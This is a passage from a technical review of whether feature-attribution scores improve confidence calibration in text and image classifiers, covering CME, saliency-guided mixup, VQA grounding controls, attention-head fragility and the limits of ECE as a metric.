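Neither pattern depends on which words the classifier relied on. If large integrated-gradients scores go with high confidence, as Li and colleagues' rule predicts, that may only reflect completeness. A method may also score well on Atanasova and colleagues' confidence-indication test partly for the same reason.

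### What the length of CME's vector measures

CME's penalty compares texts by the product of their confidence and the length of their attribution vector, whose entries come from a softmax and add up to 1. For a text of $l$ words, this confines the length to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}} \;\le\; \lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert_2 \;\le\; 1.$$

The length is smallest when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single word dominates. Here are some cases for a text of 20 words.

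| Raw scores before the softmax | Length of the vector |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 0.224 |
| All 3 | 0.224 |
| One word 0.05, the rest 0 | 0.224 |
| One word 1, the rest 0 | 0.237 |
| One word 3, the rest 0 | 0.53 |

The length measures how concentrated the attributions are, not how strong they are. A softmax ignores any amount added equally to all its inputs, so a review whose twenty words all have equally high scores gets the same length as one whose twenty words all score zero. Li and colleagues wanted to distinguish clear evidence from missing evidence, but the formula can't do so in this case.

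The length also changes little when the scores are small. If every raw score lies between 0 and 1, the length is at most $(1+e)/(2\sqrt{e}) \approx 1.13$ times its minimum, regardless of the number of words. Scores in this range are plausible if the output is a probability, because each score is a straight-line estimate of how much the probability would change if the attention weight dropped to zero, and a probability can't change by more than 1. The estimate can overshoot where the curve is steep, but gradients tend to be tiny at high confidence.

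When the length hardly varies, CME's penalty for two texts of $l$ words is approximately

$$\max(0,\, t_i - t_j)^2 \approx \frac{1}{l}\,\max(0,\, c_i - c_j)^2,$$

where $t$ is the product and $c$ the confidence. This is the confidence penalty of Xin and colleagues with a smaller weight. The attributions would also receive almost no training signal, because the length is at its minimum when the scores are equal and its slope there is zero.

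When texts differ in length, the number of words could matter more than the attributions. A misclassified text of 10 words with confidence 0.60 and flat attributions gets $0.316 \times 0.60 = 0.19$. A correctly classified text of 40 words with confidence 0.95 and flat attributions gets $0.158 \times 0.95 = 0.15$. CME penalises this pair even though the two confidences are already in the right order. Li and colleagues compare texts of similar length and mention multiplying the products by $\sqrt{l}$ as an option, which would remove this effect for flat attributions. They don't state whether their results include that step.

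It is also unclear which gradient the scores use. The formula uses the gradient of the output, but the algorithm back-propagates the classification loss immediately before it computes the attributions. If the program reuses those gradients, the scores contain information about the true label. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the logits has magnitude $1 - p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability of the true class. At confidence 0.9, that is 0.9 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a right one, so a word with the same effect on the logits would score nine times as high in the misclassified text. The penalty, which is meant to compare attributions, would then partly compare the classifier's errors with each other.

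Li and colleagues don't report how large the raw scores are. Their code is public, so anyone could rerun it, record the scores and vector lengths during training, and see how much the lengths vary between texts of the same size.

### The case for attributions in CME's own ablation

Li and colleagues tested whether the attributions matter by training variants of CME with BERT on QQP, the Quora question pairs. Using only confidence in the penalty generally gave a higher ECE than the other variants, and using attention weights without the gradient also increased the error. This is the most direct evidence that scaled attention contributes something, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and they report it in just two sentences and a chart.

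Plain attention weights add up to 1, so if the softmax stays in place, the vector length for a 20-word text must lie between 0.224 and 0.237. Plain attention should therefore behave almost exactly like a weak confidence penalty. If scaled attention does better, its raw scores are probably large enough to affect training, which would be evidence against the suspicion that the factor does nothing.

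However, the confidence-only comparison may not be fair. Inputs in QQP average about 31 tokens (words or parts of words). With flat attributions and no multiplication by $\sqrt{l}$, the vector-length factor reduces the penalty to about $1/31$ of its size. Removing this factor but keeping the same $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty in the loss, makes the penalty roughly 31 times as strong. Li and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for the full method by its ECE and don't mention choosing it again for the variants. The confidence-only variant could have done worse simply because its penalty was too strong.

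A penalty on confidence alone can be effective. Xin and colleagues tested one, which they call error regularisation, on four models and four evaluation sets. The area under the risk–coverage curve fell in 14 of the 16 comparisons. For BERT-large on one part of MNLI, reversed pairs, in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a right one, fell from 2.45% to 2.17% of all pairs. Both measures concern ranking, so they don't show how much of CME's reduction in ECE the same penalty would achieve without attributions.

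Temperature scaling gives a better idea of how well a classifier can be calibrated without attributions, at least in-domain. The figures are the ECE percentages that Li and colleagues report for BERT.

| Test data | Ordinary BERT with temperature scaling | CME | CME with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.14 | 1.11 | 0.64 |
| QQP | 0.97 | 1.66 | 0.70 |
| SWAG | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.69 |

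Fitting a single number to the logits worked about as well as CME on SNLI and better on the other two datasets. Combining the two methods lowered the error further, but this extra gain was larger than the variation between random seeds only on QQP. Most of the in-domain improvement therefore doesn't require information about words.

Neither the ablation nor the main experiments test a version of CME with random or shuffled attributions. So even if CME beat the confidence-only penalty in a fair comparison, it would be unclear whether the improvement needed each text's own attributions or whether any varying factor would have produced it.

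### Saliency maps without words

Park and Caragea compared their method with a random choice of blending partners, but the saliency maps that guide their choice contain the model's error for each class, $|p_k - y_k|$, not word scores. The method pairs easy examples with hard ones, and hard with easy, using the cosine similarity of their maps, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths.

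This definition is the same in the paper's text and its algorithm. Hidden representations would vary with the wording, but the method uses them only afterwards, when it blends them.

With three classes, such a map shows which classes the model confuses. Suppose that for a pair of sentences labelled "follows", the model gives a probability of 0.8 to "follows" and 0.2 to "neither". For another pair, labelled "neither", it gives 0.2 to "follows" and 0.8 to "neither". Both maps are $(0.2, 0.2, 0)$, so the method treats the two examples as perfectly similar, despite their different labels and possibly unrelated topics. If the probabilities were 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the map would be $(0.02, 0.02, 0)$, which has the same direction and so still counts as perfectly similar.

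With two classes, as in QQP, no partner is more similar than any other. The two entries of each map are always equal, because whatever probability the true class lacks goes to the other class. Every map therefore points in the same direction, and every cosine similarity is 1.

In an ablation, Park and Caragea replaced the chosen partners with random ones from the opposite half. Before temperature scaling, ECE rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, including from 2.26% to 9.51% for BERT on MNLI. The choice of partners therefore seems to matter, and according to the published definition, the useful information is the pattern of the model's errors.

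On QQP, random partners raised BERT's ECE from 1.70% to 5.97% but lowered RoBERTa's from 2.18% to 0.98%. The maps can't explain either change if all partners are equally similar. Rounding errors or the order of the data may have determined which partner the method chose, or the program may have computed a different map from the one in the paper.

Park and Caragea (2022) later proposed TDMixUp, which instead characterises training examples by confidence, variability and margin. They report that it also lowers BERT's calibration error, both in-domain and out-of-domain.

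These methods are useful comparisons for CME because they show how well information about the model's outputs can calibrate it. Before temperature scaling, BERT with saliency-guided blending had an ECE of 1.29% on SNLI and 2.05% on QQP, slightly higher than with CME. On HellaSWAG, its ECE was 5.49%, less than half of CME's 11.64%. So a method that doesn't use word scores, at least as its paper defines it, calibrated BERT much better on the dataset where CME's error was highest.

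### Irrelevant image regions that helped as much as relevant ones

Researchers have run the missing control in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. These models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer for that type of question. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this by changing how common the answers are between training and test data.

HINT and SCR are two methods meant to make models rely on the picture. They compute gradient scores for its regions and add a penalty when the scores conflict with human evidence about which regions matter. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by 8 to 10 percentage points. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with cues that should not have helped. They either inverted the human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as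 important, or used random scores. Accuracy without any cues was 40.1%.

| Cues used in training | HINT accuracy (%) | SCR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn in every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between cues were not statistically significant. Models trained with different cues also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more of them.

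Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning that the penalty keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9% and weakened the model's habit of giving common answers. On a related dataset where the common answers stayed the same, HINT reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. To test whether regularisation explained the gains, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the cues with a crude penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero, including the right one. The model reached 48.9% accuracy when this penalty was applied to a fixed 1% of the training data.

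Training on the human cues had some effect on the attributions. After HINT was trained on them, the region with the highest gradient score was among the three most relevant for 30% of its right answers. The percentage was lower with the other cues, but accuracy rose just as much.

CME may also owe its gains to regularisation, but the two cases differ. Shrestha and colleagues measured accuracy on a benchmark that rewards forgetting, while CME left accuracy almost unchanged and lowered ECE. CME also uses no human cues that could be replaced with random ones, so the equivalent test would be to give a text the attributions of another text.

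The negative result doesn't apply to every method of this kind, since *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) improved accuracy in tests where random cues reduced it. It uses several penalties to train a model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, be uncertain when it sees only irrelevant ones, give irrelevant regions low scores, and match human importance scores. On test questions with a changed mix of answers, accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, a set of artificial scenes, rose from 36.8% to 43.8%, but fell to 33.3% with random cues. On two sets of natural images, human cues also improved accuracy and random cues reduced it.

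Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that earlier tests made such methods look worse than they are. The models received a list of detected objects instead of the picture, and this list contained everything relevant for only 30% of the training questions. Reich and Schultz added the missing objects in training and tested on questions with complete lists. On questions with a changed mix of answers, HINT had reduced accuracy by 1.1 points but now raised it by 1.6, and the gain from VisFIS grew from 1.7 points to 6.3. Random cues may match real ones partly because the real ones often pointed to the wrong objects. The same could happen with text if the real attributions were unfaithful, so finding that random attributions work as well would not by itself show that faithful ones are useless.

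Ying and colleagues also used measurements on familiar data to predict each model's overall accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on the familiar data alone correlated 0.863 with accuracy on the shifted data. Adding the model's average confidence raised the correlation to 0.907, while adding measures of how plausible and faithful the explanations were left it almost unchanged, at 0.861. Confidence did not help for a second type of network.

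### Controls with text since 2025

In recent control experiments with text, models also improved without correct explanations. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that training attention towards random words often improved classifiers as much as training it towards human rationales. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a language model, to rate conversations on a five-point scale, either from the ratings alone or from ratings with written explanations. Explanations improved the results in all 18 combinations of dataset and task. But some kinds of random word sequences also helped, as long as they shared vocabulary with the real explanations.

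Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as structured noise and regularises training. The models trained on ratings alone often began to overfit after one pass through the data, while those trained with explanations did not. Training with explanations also concentrated the model's final probabilities on fewer ratings, so it affected confidence as well as accuracy. This does not show whether the confidence was better calibrated.

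The effect of wrong explanations depends on how a system uses them. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) replaced the explanations in language-model prompts. Random explanations from the same dataset had mixed effects, while those from another domain consistently made performance worse. A useful control should therefore differ from the real explanations only in how well it matches the example, since nonsense may fail for reasons other than the mismatch.

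Attributions tested with that kind of control can reveal information about a model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much an explanation helps predict the answers of the language model Llama 3. Giving the sentence with the highest attribution improved exact matches by 16.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for a random sentence. When the explanation consisted of single words, both the highest-scoring and the random words did poorly. This is discouraging for word scores, although predicting a model's answer is different from predicting whether that answer is right.

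*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar case in selective prediction. When language models trained to decline difficult questions seem to beat a simple confidence threshold, most of the advantage comes from better answers, and little from better decisions about when to decline. CME's accuracy barely changed, so better answers can't explain its lower ECE, but a general reduction in overconfidence still could.

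### An experiment that would settle the matter for text

The decisive comparison for CME would keep the link between attributions and confidence but break the link between attributions and words. One could train five versions of the same classifier:

1. Ordinary training.
2. Training with a penalty on confidence alone.
3. CME as published.
4. CME with each vector length treated as a fixed number during the update, so that the penalty can change the confidence but not the attributions.
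5. The same as version 4, except that each text borrows its vector length from another text with similar confidence and a similar number of words.

The key comparison is between versions 4 and 5, which have the same penalty, about the same spread of vector lengths and the same relationship between length and confidence. If they are equally well calibrated, a text's own attributions add nothing to its confidence score in this method. If version 4 is better calibrated, the attributions do help. Comparing versions 3 and 4 would then show whether pushing the attributions themselves helps further. A batch of 32 contains few close matches, so the program would need to store lengths from recent batches and borrow from those.

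Versions 2 to 5 each need a separate search for $\lambda$ over an equally large range, because the vector length changes the strength of the penalty. All five versions should also have a fitted temperature, so that differences in general overconfidence don't determine the result. Reporting AUROC alongside ECE would show whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Five random seeds, the number that Li and colleagues used, would probably be too few. On QQP, the ECE of both ordinary BERT and CME had a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across seeds. With five seeds per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 0.32 points. For a difference of 0.3 points to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 22 seeds. Li and colleagues report training times of three to four hours on one A100 GPU, so training five versions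 with 22 seeds each would take up to 440 GPU hours on QQP, plus the search for $\lambda$.

Existing sanity checks can't replace this experiment. One check replaces a network's weights with random values and another trains it on shuffled labels, and the attributions should change in both cases. Sarpong and Commey regard these checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for a later task. For example, scaled attention might pass both checks and still not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones at the same confidence.

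For a calibrator like Ye and Durrett's, the experiment takes much less computation because the question-answering model doesn't need retraining. One would swap the LIME scores between questions with similar probabilities and word types, refit the random forest and compare its ranking with that of the original forest. Their control removed the attribution features, whereas this one would keep the same number of features with the same range of values. Any advantage the original scores still had would have to come from their match to the individual question.

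## Does knowing what a model relied on show whether it is right?

Even if an attribution method always highlighted the words a classifier relied on, it would not show how often answers based on those words are right, because that depends on how people use those words in film reviews.

### Four cases

A sentiment classifier correctly labels "An enjoyable evening at the cinema" positive with confidence 0.95. An attribution method highlights "enjoyable", and deleting that word lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.45, so the explanation is faithful.

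The same classifier also labels "It should have been an enjoyable evening" positive with confidence 0.95. "Enjoyable" again gets the top score, and deleting it again lowers the probability to 0.45. This explanation is just as faithful, but the label is wrong because the reviewer is complaining. The classifier relied strongly on a word that, in this sentence, is bad evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

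Li and colleagues' intuition fails on this second review. Under their rule, confidence should be high because one word has a high score for the predicted class and a low score for the other class. CME's penalty can lower confidence in such mistakes during training, but only because the training labels show which predictions are wrong. The two reviews have the same attributions and the same confidence, so any adjustment based only on these will give both reviews the same new confidence.

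A score can also be useful without describing the classifier. Suppose a program scores each word by how rare it is in English, without running the classifier. The classifier may make more mistakes on reviews full of rare words. Suppose it gives 200 reviews a confidence of 0.88, and is right on 96 of the 100 with the lowest total rarity scores and 80 of the 100 with the highest. The original confidence was calibrated, since 88% of the answers are right, but using 0.96 for the low-scoring group and 0.80 for the high-scoring group is more informative.

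Other scores are neither faithful nor useful. The earlier method that credits everything to the first word of every review satisfies completeness, but it misdescribes the classifier, and the size of its scores depends only on the confidence we already had.

### What has to be added

Labelled examples can show how often a classifier is right when it relies on a particular word. If it labelled 100 reviews positive with confidence 0.95, "enjoyable" had the top score in each, and 80 of the labels were correct, then 0.80 would be a better confidence for such reviews, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/100} = 0.04$. With only 25 reviews the standard error would be 0.08, and most words are the top word in far fewer reviews than that. Ye and Durrett's calibrator avoids this problem by grouping words by type.

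Without labels, one needs to know beforehand which words should matter. For example, "Posting" in a message header is clearly a poor reason to conclude that the message is about atheism, though the conclusion may still be true. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing about safety arguments for autonomous systems, use a distinction from informal logic between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are only reasons to doubt it. Learning that the classifier relied on "Posting" is an undercutting defeater, so the confidence should fall to whatever the rest of the message supports, which might be 0.5 or 0.9.

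Prior knowledge can also mislead, because good models sometimes need features that are uninformative on their own. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, discuss suppressors, features that a model uses to remove noise from other features. Suppose we want to predict $y$ from two measurements, where the noise $n$ is unrelated to $y$:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad F(x) = x_1 - x_2 = y$$

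The model is always right, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $y$. If $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, the output is $4 - 3 = 1$, and setting $x_2$ to zero would change it to 4. A faithful attribution must therefore give $x_2$ a large score, and methods that do so score well on removal tests. Someone who knew that $x_2$ was unrelated to $y$ might see this large score and wrongly lower the model's confidence.

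Similarly, a review classifier could use a reviewer's name to discount praise from someone who words everything warmly, even if the name alone doesn't predict whether a review is positive. Clark and colleagues conclude that telling such cases apart from harmful shortcuts requires knowing how the features and the answer are causally related, which attributions can't provide.

### Attributions that follow whatever stands out

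Clark and colleagues also tested whether attributions distinguish informative features from conspicuous ones. They trained image classifiers on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermarks. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

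| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the networks in the top row had learned to use the watermark. If attributions reflected how informative a feature was, the watermark should have scored much higher in these networks than in the others.

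Clark and colleagues measured how strongly five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, highlighted watermarks in images. They divided the average score in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, however the network had been trained. Depending on the method and the networks compared, the presence of a watermark explained 42% to 72% of the variance in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which involves no trained network, produced a similar pattern.

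Clark and colleagues infer that the scores depend mostly on the image and little on the model. The watermark results alone don't establish this, because a feature can affect a network's output without being informative. Networks trained without watermarks did worse on watermarked images, so the watermark affected their outputs, and a faithful method should show that.

In a further experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. New networks performed about as well as before, but for SHAP and one other method, the watermark now lowered the scores in its area instead of raising them. The likely cause is that these methods multiply by the difference between a pixel's value and a baseline value, so pixels with large values tend to get large scores. Integrated gradients does the same with word embeddings,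 so words whose embeddings contain large values might also get larger scores, but the study covered only images and one type of network.

The main problem for adjusting confidence is that the top two rows have nearly identical watermark attribution scores. When half the images in each class have watermarks, one network scores 0.79 and the other 0.89, but a user can hardly tell from the attributions which network is the better one.

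### Changing the highlighted features

Some researchers use attributions to choose which features to alter, then estimate confidence from how the prediction changes. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a measure for image classifiers. It needs no labelled data beyond the classifier's training data.

1. Compute an attribution $a_j$ for each feature $x_j$.
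2. Generate altered images by setting features to a baseline value such as black, choosing feature $j$ with probability
$$P_j = \frac{|a_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |a_k / x_k|}.$$
3. Report the share of altered images for which the predicted class stays the same.

The method was developed partly to detect manipulated images. A network labelled a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, as a banana after someone added a specially designed sticker. Masking the 0.2% of the image with the highest attributions often restored the label "yawl", while the same masking left the original photograph's label unchanged.

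This is almost the opposite of Li and colleagues' rule. The measure lowers confidence when an answer depends on one highlighted feature, whereas their rule raises it when one word stands out. In the two "enjoyable" reviews, the measure would often delete that word and flip the answer, so it would give both reviews low confidence, while Li and colleagues' rule would give both high confidence. Each approach gets one review wrong, and the attributions alone don't show which approach is right more often.

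Jha and colleagues justify step 2 with a theorem that $a_j/x_j$ approximates the network's sensitivity to feature $j$, but the proof drops a term that can be large. For the earlier function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, integrated gradients gives an attribution of 1 at $x = 2$, so the ratio is 0.5 although the slope is zero. The measure can tolerate such errors because its final value comes from running the network on altered images. Poor attributions would mainly make it change the wrong features and give a confidence that is too high.

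In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha and colleagues tested a confidence measure on a network trained on handwritten digits. The measure was above 0.85 for 70% of digit images, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of images of letters. Both the measure and accuracy fell when they rotated the digits. On digits rotated by 50 degrees, they compared the measure with a calibrated version of the network's own confidence, but only by plotting the two distributions. One NeurIPS referee found it unclear whether the measure did better than calibrated confidence, asked for its AUROC at detecting errors, and suggested combining the two. The paper contains neither result, so it doesn't show that the measure adds anything to calibrated confidence.

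Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, remove any doubt about faithfulness by proving their explanations correct. An explanation is a set $A$ of pixels that secures the prediction as long as the other pixels change by no more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{if } x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \in A \text{ and } |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for } i \notin A, \text{ then } x' \text{ gets the same class as } x.$$

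A verification program checks this for every possible change and discards pixels until it can discard no more. Even with a small network, explaining one handwritten digit took about 28 seconds.

The proof is only about how the network behaves, so a wrong prediction can have a proven explanation too. But the explanations for wrong predictions were larger. For one network, they averaged 399 of the 784 pixels, compared with 177 for correct predictions.

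Wu and colleagues tested whether explanation size can warn of errors, using 500 right and 500 wrong predictions from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and traffic signs. They describe size alone as competitive with the network's confidence. Simple classifiers that used both size and confidence were 82% accurate at recognising wrong predictions on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. They report no classifier trained on confidence alone, so these figures show at most that size matches confidence. Size and confidence may carry much of the same information, since the input usually has to change more to overturn a prediction that is far ahead of the next class.

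Size did outperform confidence at recognising images that weren't digits. Its AUROC was 0.93 for everyday photographs and 0.98 for traffic signs. This helps to reject unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't show which digits the network has misread.

### Comparing two models' explanations

Dasula and colleagues built a calibrator from disagreement between Qwen's and XGBoost's explanations. It had an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's own confidence. But Qwen's confidence was almost constant, so nearly any informative signal would have improved on it.

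Their results allow a comparison with a much simpler signal, whether the two models give the same answer. Both models were right for 65.3% of the 300 patients, XGBoost alone for 17.0%, Qwen alone for 3.0% and neither for 14.7%. There are only two possible answers, so the models agreed whenever both were right or both were wrong. Trusting Qwen when they agree and distrusting it otherwise gives the correct verdict for $65.3 + 17.0 = 82.3\%$ of patients. The AUROC of this rule is

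$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{65.3}{68.3} + \frac{17.0}{31.7}\right) \approx 0.75,$$

where the fractions are the share of Qwen's right answers that the rule trusts and the share of its wrong answers that it distrusts. The calibrator gave the correct verdict for 77% of patients. Comparing the two answers would therefore have worked better than comparing the reasons for them, and anyone who has XGBoost's explanation also has its answer.

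A simpler calibrator in the same study had the lowest ECE, 0.043, but an AUROC of only 0.551. It mostly corrected the average confidence and did little to distinguish the patients Qwen got wrong from those it got right.

### Switching off parts of the network

*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes the most careful comparison with plain confidence. Its signal is based on attention heads rather than word scores. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another, and the signal measures whether an answer depends on particular heads.

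1. The model writes its answer in the usual way.
2. In one layer, about 60% of the way through the network, each of the 32 heads is switched off with probability 0.15. The program repeats this 40 times with different random choices.
3. Each time, it records the probabilities that the altered model gives to possible words at every position of the original answer.
4. It calculates how much the altered models disagree, reduces the result where they disagree only between similar words such as "sleep" and "sleeping", and averages over the answer.

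With $p^{(s)}$ for the probabilities from altered model $s$, $\bar{p}$ for their average over all $S$ models and $H$ for entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, the disagreement is

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H\bigl(p^{(s)}\bigr).$$

If two altered models both give "garden" and "bedroom" a probability of 0.5, their disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical, even though each is uncertain. If one gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the disagreement is $0.69 - 0.33 \approx 0.37$. An answer is fragile if switching off a few heads changes it.

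Kim and colleagues predicted that fragility would reveal errors when the model has to find the answer in a supplied text, because attention heads do much of that work. They expected that it would not reveal errors when the model answers from memory, since language models seem to store facts mostly in other components. They used CoQA (conversations about a passage), SQuAD and BabiQA (short artificial stories about where people and things are) to test answers from supplied texts, and TriviaQA without its accompanying documents to test answers from memory.

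Fragility correlates strongly with ordinary uncertainty. To test what it adds, the researchers removed the part of the fragility score predictable from the answer's probability and entropy, then checked whether the remainder still separated wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the remainder's AUROC for two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with 95% intervals.

| Data | Source of the answer | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
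|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | Supplied text | 0.589 (0.547–0.627) | 0.603 (0.558–0.641) |
| CoQA | Supplied text | 0.549 (0.501–0.595) | 0.517 (0.472–0.560) |
| SQuAD | Supplied text | 0.550 (0.516–0.584) | 0.543 (0.504–0.586) |
| TriviaQA | Memory | 0.495 (0.465–0.524) | 0.511 (0.475–0.547) |

The remainder beat chance in five of the six combinations with a supplied text and in neither of the two without one. But adding fragility to probability and entropy raised the AUROC for detecting errors by only 0.02 at most. When Kim and colleagues repeated the random switching, the smaller model's SQuAD result also fell to about chance, with an AUROC of 0.501.

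Fragility helped identify errors most among confident answers. On BabiQA, the smaller model was wrong on 31% of its confident but fragile answers and 10% of its confident and stable ones. For some confident errors, most of the altered models repeated the wrong place, "bedroom", while a minority gave the right one, "garden".

A system could use this by answering only when the model is both confident and stable. Kim and colleagues took the more confident half of the answers, then discarded half of those, either the most fragile or the ones with the highest entropy. The table shows the percentage of the remaining answers that were wrong.

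| Data | Confident half | After discarding fragile answers | After discarding high-entropy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0 | 5.6 | 9.2 |
| CoQA | 13.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| TriviaQA (memory) | 34.4 | 14.7 | 13.3 |

On BabiQA this means about 14 errors instead of 23 among 250 answers, but the system must decline three questions in four to achieve it. When Kim and colleagues trained a logistic regression to decide which 70%, 80% or 90% of questions to answer, adding fragility made no detectable difference. They explain that the useful information is concentrated among the confident answers. A logistic regression without interaction terms gives fragility the same weight at every level of confidence, so a more flexible calibrator, such as a random forest, might use it better.

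The signal also doesn't work for every model. On BabiQA, switching off heads barely changed the output of Llama 2 7B, whether its answer was right or wrong. Fragility had an AUROC of 0.60 there, compared with 0.75 for the answer's probability.

The contrast between supplied text and memory could reflect other differences between the datasets, so Kim and colleagues also ran SQuAD with the passages removed. They scored how well each signal ranked the answers, from 0 for a random order to 1 for an ideal one. With the passages, fragility scored 0.034 below the answer's probability, a difference that chance could explain. Without them, it scored 0.054 below, which was statistically significant. The two gaps are close, so the experiment only weakly supports the prediction.

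The TriviaQA results show most clearly that a model's reliance on something can be real without indicating whether its answer is right. There too, confident but fragile answers were wrong more often than confident and stable ones, by 28 percentage points, but probability and entropy already accounted for the whole difference. To check whether fragile answers really depended on particular heads, Kim and colleagues took the 200 most fragile words from each dataset and switched off the four heads that mattered most for each word. The model's choice changed for 19% of the words on SQuAD, 36% on CoQA, 41% on BabiQA and 57% on TriviaQA. Among the 200 least fragile words, it changed for at most 1%. Fragility therefore reflected real dependence on all four datasets, and the dependence was strongest on TriviaQA, where fragility gave no further information about errors beyond probability and entropy.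 Kim and colleagues suggest that attention heads retrieve a stored fact in much the same way whether the model knows it well or poorly, so disrupting the retrieval doesn't reveal whether the fact is right.

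## Do the calibration gains hold beyond the original benchmarks?

The evidence for CME is its ECE on six datasets, measured on BERT and RoBERTa in 2022. The strength of that evidence depends on what a lower ECE means, which methods CME was compared with, and whether later work found similar results.

### What a lower ECE leaves open

Suppose two classifiers each label 100 reviews and get 90 right. The first reports a confidence of 0.9 every time. The second reports 1.0 for 80 reviews, all labeled correctly, and 0.5 for the other 20, half of them labeled correctly. Both have an ECE of zero, but only the second classifier's confidence scores show which labels are more likely to be wrong.

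| Measure | Always 0.9 | 1.0 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.14 |

With $c_i$ for the confidence of prediction $i$ and $z_i$ equal to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the last two measures are

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln c_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr].$$

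Both are proper scores, which means reporting the true probability gives the best expected result. They also reward confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones, so a constant confidence scores badly even if it matches the average accuracy.

Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tested a constant confidence on a real network, an image classifier that was right on 85% of ImageNet photographs. They replaced every confidence score with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 held-out images. All numbers below are multiplied by 100.

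| Treatment | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42 | 22.73 | 65.35 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59 | 21.95 | 56.83 |
| Constant confidence | 0.18 | 27.51 | 144.66 |

The constant treatment has a much better ECE, even though it is useless. The jump in log loss somewhat exaggerates the harm, because the scores here cover all 1,000 classes. The constant treatment divides the remaining 0.15 of probability equally among 999 classes, so when the network is wrong, the true class gets a probability of about 0.00015. Those cases account for 131 of the 145 points of log loss. The Brier score depends much less on how the 0.15 is divided, and it still gets worse.

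Chidambaram and Ge urge researchers to report a proper score with every calibration result. Li and colleagues report only accuracy and ECE, as do Park and Caragea. Both papers reuse the figures for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa from *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), which also reports only those two measures. Nothing suggests that CME flattens confidence to a constant, but accuracy and ECE couldn't reveal it if it did.

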